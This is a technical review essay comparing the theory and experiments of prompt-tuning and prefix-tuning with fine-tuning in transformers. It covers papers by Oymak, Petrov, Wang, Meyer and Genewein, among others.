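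Gradient descent may not select the most valuable tokens. "On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning" proves convergence to the best tokens from any starting point only for a single training input whose other tokens all have the same value. In general, it proves convergence to locally optimal tokens, if training starts with a prompt vector that has a large enough norm and points close to the corresponding max-margin direction. A locally optimal token only has to be more valuable than the tokens whose scores are exactly 1 lower under the max-margin prompt, so a better token with an even lower score may never receive attention.

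For joint training of the head and prompt, "On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning" analyses the best possible solution under a limit on the lengths of both vectors, and leaves the convergence of gradient descent as an open problem. Under the paper's conditions, as the limit is relaxed, the prompt approaches a max-margin selector of tokens, and the head approaches a max-margin classifier of the selected tokens. If the head classifies an input correctly by more than the minimum margin, the prompt only has to score that input's selected token at least as high as its other tokens, without a margin.

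### Noise in the relevant tokens

Another convenient assumption is that relevant tokens contain no noise. Barnfield, Cui and Lu (2025), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification*, drop it and make the signal weaker and rarer. All tokens in their data contain standard normal noise. In positive inputs, R of the T tokens also contain a hidden direction with strength θ, while negative inputs contain no signal. The same direction therefore serves as both q* and w*, and the classifier has to detect whether it is present. Barnfield, Cui and Lu compare attention with average pooling and with a linear classifier that has separate weights for every position.

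For a fixed number of relevant tokens, attention can reach zero error on long inputs if θ exceeds √(2 log T) by a constant factor. That threshold is roughly the largest of T standard normal values, so a relevant token must stand out from the strongest noise. The linear classifiers need θ to grow faster than √T, and if it grows more slowly, they do no better than always predicting the more common class. For 10,000 tokens, √(2 log T) is 4.3 and √T is 100.

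Replacing softmax with a function that acts on each score separately brings back the √T requirement. This result covers continuous functions that rise from 0 to 1 and are positive at zero, so noise tokens always get some weight. It does not cover erf, which worked in single-location regression, because erf(0) = 0.

Barnfield and colleagues also study training, with n and d growing in proportion while T stays fixed. They use one part of the data for two gradient steps. The first updates the head and a bias term but leaves the prompt at zero, and the second updates the prompt. They then freeze the prompt and train the head and bias fully on the remaining data. Their analysis covers general convex losses, including the logistic loss, while Theorem 3 covers only the squared loss.

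After two steps, the prompt is partly aligned with the signal. The absolute value of the cosine between them approaches 1 as the data increases, and its distance from 1 is proportional to d/n₀, where n₀ is the number of examples in the first part. This supports the linear growth in d from Theorem 3 and gives explicit constants. For example, take ten tokens, three of them relevant in positive inputs, θ = 6 and 20% positive inputs. The formula for the head after the first step gives a cosine of 0.75 with one example per dimension and 0.96 with ten. If the number of tokens T grows while the number of relevant ones stays the same, this alignment falls roughly as 1/√T.

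The prompt can also point away from the signal. Whether it does depends on the loss, the step sizes and the data, including the share of positive inputs. With the logistic loss and a minority of positive inputs, a large enough step size for the bias makes the prompt point toward the signal when data is plentiful.

The paper also derives exact formulas for the final training loss and test error, which closely match simulations in 1,000 dimensions. For the squared loss with vanishing regularisation, the test error of all three models approaches its limit at a rate of d/n₁, where n₁ is the number of examples used to train the head. Average pooling and the position-specific classifier have the same limit, but the position-specific classifier needs T times as much data to get equally close. Attention has a lower limit if its prompt is well aligned. If the first stage had too little data or unsuitable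 step sizes, attention's limit can be higher than that of average pooling, and more data for the head will not fix this.

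## Prompt-tuning compared with fine-tuning

The theorems cover one attention layer and an idealised data distribution. Oymak and colleagues also compared prompt-tuning with fine-tuning on a deeper network by adapting a small vision transformer to altered versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The transformer has 12 layers and about 5.4 million parameters. Its input is a 64 × 64 pixel image split into 256 patches, plus a CLS token, an extra trained vector whose final output goes to the classifier.

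### The image experiments

Oymak and colleagues built three datasets:

- **Full-Tiled:** four copies of a CIFAR-10 image, arranged in a square.
- **Partial-Tiled:** the same, but with random noise in place of one, two or three of the copies.
- **Embed-in-ImageNet:** one CIFAR-10 image at a random position on a background photograph from the ImageNet collection, with noise added to the background.

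The Partial-Tiled and Embed-in-ImageNet datasets imitate the contextual mixture model. Relevant patches make up a quarter to three quarters of a Partial-Tiled image and about a quarter of an Embed-in-ImageNet image. The ImageNet backgrounds are harder than the theory's irrelevant tokens because they show real objects.

After training on Full-Tiled, the network classified 80.43% of that dataset's test images correctly. Without further training, it scored 56.35% on Partial-Tiled and 17.97% on Embed-in-ImageNet, where guessing would give 10%. Oymak et al. then adapted it to each of these two datasets, using 100%, 10% or 2% of the 50,000 training images.

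Full fine-tuning updated every parameter. Prompt-tuning updated only the prompt vectors, which sat between the CLS token and the first patch. There were three versions:

- **Prompt-tuning-I** adds vectors at the input of the first layer only.
- **Prompt-tuning-II** adds the same vectors at the input of every layer.
- **Prompt-tuning-III** adds different vectors at the input of every layer.

With all 50,000 images, full fine-tuning had the highest accuracy on both datasets. With 10% or 2% of the images, the best prompt method beat it on Embed-in-ImageNet. Oymak and colleagues explain this by overfitting: Embed-in-ImageNet differs so much from Full-Tiled that fine-tuning benefits little from the pretraining. Their largest prompts had 460,800 parameters, less than a tenth of the network's total. (The paper says this took 2,000 prompt vectors, but the parameter count fits 200 per layer.)

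This pattern is more consistent with the idea that training fewer parameters reduces overfitting than with the advantage in Theorem 1. If prompts could represent something that fine-tuning could not, the difference should be clearest with plenty of data, but full fine-tuning did better there.

### Fine-tuning only the first attention layer

At reviewers' suggestion, Oymak and colleagues also fine-tuned only the first layer's attention weights, a setup closer to the one-layer theory. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with 100 prompt vectors (100 per layer for version III).

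| Method | Trainable parameters | Embed, all data | Embed, 10% | Embed, 2% | Partial, all data | Partial, 10% | Partial, 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-tuning-I | 19,200 | 31.89 | 28.06 | 20.52 | 68.46 | 67.68 | 64.81 |
| Prompt-tuning-II | 19,200 | 38.48 | 36.76 | 33.62 | 72.04 | 70.95 | 68.14 |
| Prompt-tuning-III | about 230,000 | 47.81 | 42.96 | 36.13 | 74.40 | 73.09 | 69.40 |
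| First-layer attention | 148,200 | 30.35 | 18.53 | 15.46 | 73.95 | 70.44 | 65.04 |

Version III came first in every column, but it acts on all 12 layers and trains over 50% more parameters than first-layer fine-tuning. Version I is a fairer comparison because it also acts only at the bottom of the network. It beat first-layer fine-tuning on Embed-in-ImageNet, though by only 1.5 points with all the data, and did worse on Partial-Tiled at every data size. Version II did worse than first-layer fine-tuning on Partial-Tiled with all the data but better with 10% and 2%, while training about an eighth as many parameters.

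First-layer fine-tuning did surprisingly poorly on Embed-in-ImageNet. With 2% of the data it reached 15.46% accuracy, less than the 17.97% the network scored before any adaptation. Overfitting could explain this, but so could the training settings, since Oymak et al. used a base learning rate of 0.001 for fine-tuning and 0.1 for prompts. The tables also don't report variation across repeated runs, so a lead as small as 74.40 to 73.95 means little.

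Version II has the same number of parameters as version I but beat it in every column. The theory can't explain this, since the three versions are identical in a one-layer network.

### How the experiments differ from the theory

In the theory, no token attends to the prompt, and a trained head w takes the prompt's own output as input. In the experiments, the classifier stays frozen and uses the CLS token's output, so a prompt can influence the prediction only if other tokens attend to it.

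Versions II and III may depart even further from the theory. Oymak and colleagues do not say what happens to the outputs at the prompt positions when new prompt vectors enter at the next layer. If the new vectors replace them, as in prefix-tuning, the network discards what the prompts gathered from the patches. The prompts then work only because other positions attend to them, which is the opposite of the mechanism in the theorems.

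The fine-tuned network also has a dedicated query, which the self-attention baseline in Theorem 1 lacks. Its CLS token is a trained vector that queries all the patches and passes its output to a classifier, which is nearly what the prompt does in the theory. Theorem 1 therefore gives no reason to expect this network to do worse when fine-tuned.

The most direct evidence for the mechanism is a picture of attention weights from 50 version III prompts to the 256 patches of one Embed-in-ImageNet image. In the early layers the weights follow the tiling pattern of the pretraining data, and in deeper layers they highlight where the photograph is embedded. This is what the theory would suggest, but it is only one image, which Oymak and colleagues call representative. They do not show the CLS token's attention for comparison, and the frozen network might attend to the photograph without any prompts.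 The caption also calls the prompts keys, whereas in the theory the prompt supplies the query.

### When other tokens attend to the prompt

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) reaches a much less favourable conclusion about prompts. It shows that a prefix cannot change the relative attention among the other tokens within the same layer.

The argument takes one line. Let tᵢ be the attention output of token i without a prefix. Adding one prefix vector puts an extra term in the denominator of the softmax and leaves the other scores alone. If token i now gives the prefix a share αᵢ of its attention, and the prefix has the value v, the new output is

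αᵢv + (1 − αᵢ)tᵢ

Suppose a token divides its attention among three others as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A prefix that takes half the attention leaves 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, still in the ratio 6:3:1. The prefix also shifts the output towards a vector v that is the same for every input. Fine-tuning can change the query and key matrices, and so can reorder the attention.

A longer prefix allows more directions, because v becomes a weighted mix of several values and the weights can depend on the token. Petrov and colleagues found that the attention on each trained prefix vector stayed nearly constant across inputs, so these extra directions were largely unused.

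They tested the consequences on small transformers. A model with one layer and one attention head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Fine-tuning it to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy, while training a prefix for the same task gave 0%. The model had learned to attend to the smallest digits first, and no prefix could reverse that order.

Prefixes worked well when the model had already learned the relevant skills in pretraining. Petrov and colleagues pretrained a model on a mixture of four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. With nothing to indicate the task, the model got each one right about a quarter of the time. A prefix for a single task raised accuracy on it to between 90% and 98%. With a prefix, a 40-layer model pretrained on the same mixture could also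 perform a new combination, sorting in ascending order and then adding one, with 93% accuracy, but it reached only 1% on replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs.

The number of parameters does not explain that failure. In a four-layer model, LoRA reached 92% on the counting task, and a prefix with the same number of parameters reached 0%.

### Two examples that no prompt can fit

The same formula leads to a stronger negative result in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023), which constructs two training examples that a one-layer transformer cannot fit, however long the prompt. Each input has two tokens. The second token, x₀, is the same in both inputs, but the task requires a different output for it in each.

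Since x₀ and the prompt are the same in both inputs, the prompt moves the output of x₀ towards the same point v in both, and only the share α can differ. Suppose the original attention outputs are (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the required outputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). For the first input, v must lie on the line through (0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0), where the third coordinate is always 0. For the second, v must lie on the line through (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), where the third coordinate is always 1. No v satisfies both conditions, so a longer prompt doesn't help, because it only gives a different v.

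A full transformer layer also contains an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately after attention. The theorem therefore requires conditions that stop the MLP from merging the cases, and enough dimensions for the lines not to intersect. Fine-tuning the MLP solves the problem easily, because the MLP only has to map two different vectors to two chosen outputs. In experiments with ten-dimensional tokens, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues found that the error of prompt-tuning stopped falling beyond a certain prompt length, whereas fine-tuning the MLP or applying LoRA to it reduced the error to almost zero.

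But they also prove that, for any required precision, there is a transformer that prompts alone can steer to approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions. Its weights store a huge collection of functions, and the prompt selects one. So what prompts can do depends on the pretrained weights, and ordinary pretraining is unlikely to produce weights like these.

### Why these results do not contradict Theorem 1

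Petrov and colleagues' result concerns the queries of the existing tokens. In Oymak and colleagues' theory, masking sets every αᵢ to zero, so the prompt has no effect on those queries. The prompt acts only through its own new query, which Petrov and colleagues' result does not restrict.

The two papers also compare different things. Petrov and colleagues take one network and ask whether a prefix can do what changing its weights can. Oymak and colleagues give the prompt model an extra query, output and head, and compare it with a fine-tuned self-attention layer that has none of these. If that layer had them too, it could represent everything the prompt model can by ignoring its other outputs. Theorem 1 is therefore better evidence for the value of a dedicated query than for a weakness of fine-tuning.

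With two layers, a prefix can do something close to what the theory describes. Petrov and colleagues work out how a prefix in the first layer affects scores in the second, leaving out the MLP and other components for simplicity. With M now standing for the second layer's query-key matrix, the score of token j for the query of token i is, up to a constant factor,

αᵢαⱼ vᵀMv + αⱼ(1 − αᵢ) tᵢᵀMv + αᵢ(1 − αⱼ) vᵀMtⱼ + (1 − αᵢ)(1 − αⱼ) tᵢᵀMtⱼ

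Suppose the CLS token gives nearly all its first-layer attention to the prefix, while the image patches give the prefix almost none. For the CLS query, αᵢ is then close to 1 and αⱼ close to 0, so the score of each patch is roughly vᵀMtⱼ. This has the same form as the prompt-attention score pᵀMxₜ, with v in place of the prompt p. In effect, the first layer replaces the query that the CLS token uses in the second layer.

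This could allow the mechanism in the theorems to operate in the image experiments, though Oymak and colleagues did not test whether it does. The prefix still cannot change M, so it cannot give the network a new way of comparing two input tokens. Counting repeated digits requires such a comparison, unlike finding tokens that point along a fixed context vector.

### Attention does change in large language models

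Wang, Chen and colleagues, who proposed PrefixMemory-Tuning, doubt that fixed attention patterns explain why prefix-tuning does badly on modern language models. They trained prefixes for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, removed the attention on the prefix, and plotted the remaining attention, rescaled to sum to one. The patterns in the final layer had changed considerably. This is consistent with the work of Petrov and colleagues. Their algebra rules out such changes only within the layer where the prefix acts, and their two-layer formula predicts them. However, the plots cover only one example from each of two datasets.

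A second measurement compares the internal representations of the adapted and original Qwen models at layer 18, on a score where 1 means identical. LoRA scored 0.998, while prefixes scored 0.880 with 16 vectors, 0.824 with 32 and 0.796 with 64, so longer prefixes changed the representations more. The score only loosely approximates the change in attention patterns, because a prefix also alters representations directly by mixing in its own value. Wang, Chen and colleagues treat it as a close approximation.

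They argue that the prefix and the input compete for the same attention. If all scores were equal, a 32-vector prefix would receive half the attention with an input of 32 tokens but only 1% with an input of 3,168. The prefix may overwhelm the shorter input, and it has hardly any effect on the longer one. The prompt in Oymak and colleagues' theory avoids this competition because it is masked.

PrefixMemory-Tuning removes the competition by taking the prefix out of the softmax. It keeps the original attention output and adds a term computed from the token's query and a trained matrix. Wang, Chen and colleagues compared methods on three classification tasks and two models, training on one example per class. PrefixMemory-Tuning beat LoRA by an average of 8.1 percentage points and prefix-tuning by 29.4. But the method also replaces the prefix with a more flexible component, so it is unclear how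 much of the gain comes from removing the competition.

Ordinary prefix-tuning did worse than LoRA and full fine-tuning in all six comparisons. On questions about dates, for example, LLaMA2 scored 21.3% with a prefix, 38.8% with full fine-tuning and 67.4% with LoRA. So the advantage that Oymak and colleagues saw for prompts on small datasets in Embed-in-ImageNet does not reliably extend to language models. The size of the gap may be misleading, though. Wang, Chen and colleagues list a single learning rate of 0.00002, whereas Oymak and colleagues used a rate 100 times higher for prompts than for fine-tuning. If the prefixes were trained at the same low rate as the other methods, they may have had too little training.

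### How much a prompt can store and which tasks it can reach

Most of the limits above come from particular architectures or small models. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) proves limits for any transformer. The number of input-output pairs that a transformer can reliably learn from a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. This number also has a ceiling that no prompt length can overcome, which depends on the transformer's weights and on how large the token vectors may be. Beyond that ceiling, the share of possible outputs that prompts can reach falls exponentially with the number of pairs.

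For one layer, Meyer and colleagues extend the two-example result of Wang, Chauhan and colleagues and drop its assumptions. They show that, for two given inputs, nearly all the pairs of outputs a prompt can produce lie in a thin slice of the output space.

Meyer and colleagues cite "On the Role of Attention in Prompt-tuning", alongside Petrov and colleagues, as work that analyses the difference in performance between prompt-tuning and full fine-tuning. This somewhat overstates the scope of the theory, which compares prompts with a single self-attention layer. The limits that Meyer and colleagues describe have little bearing on the contextual mixture model, because they concern arbitrary pairs that the prompt has to memorise one by one. In the mixture model, a single vector along q* works for every input.

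In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) examine which tasks a prompt can get a pretrained network to perform at all. They start by observing that a network trained on many tasks comes to behave like a Bayesian predictor, with the pretraining mix of tasks as a prior that it updates on its input. A prompt then acts as evidence about which task the network is facing. From this they derive criteria for when an optimal prompt exists, and identify limits that only changing the weights can remove.

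Coin flips illustrate both cases. Suppose the pretraining data came from coins of every possible bias, all equally likely. A long prompt with 80% heads prepares the predictor almost perfectly for a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. But suppose each new sequence comes from one of two equally likely coins, one with 20% heads and the other with 80%. The ideal predictor would start with a prior that has sharp peaks at 20% and 80%. No prompt of coin flips can produce this prior, because updating a uniform prior on flips never gives more than one peak. Changing the weights could build in both peaks.

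The argument is strongest for prompts made of ordinary tokens. A trained prompt vector need not correspond to any real input, so it can put the network into states that no real input would produce.
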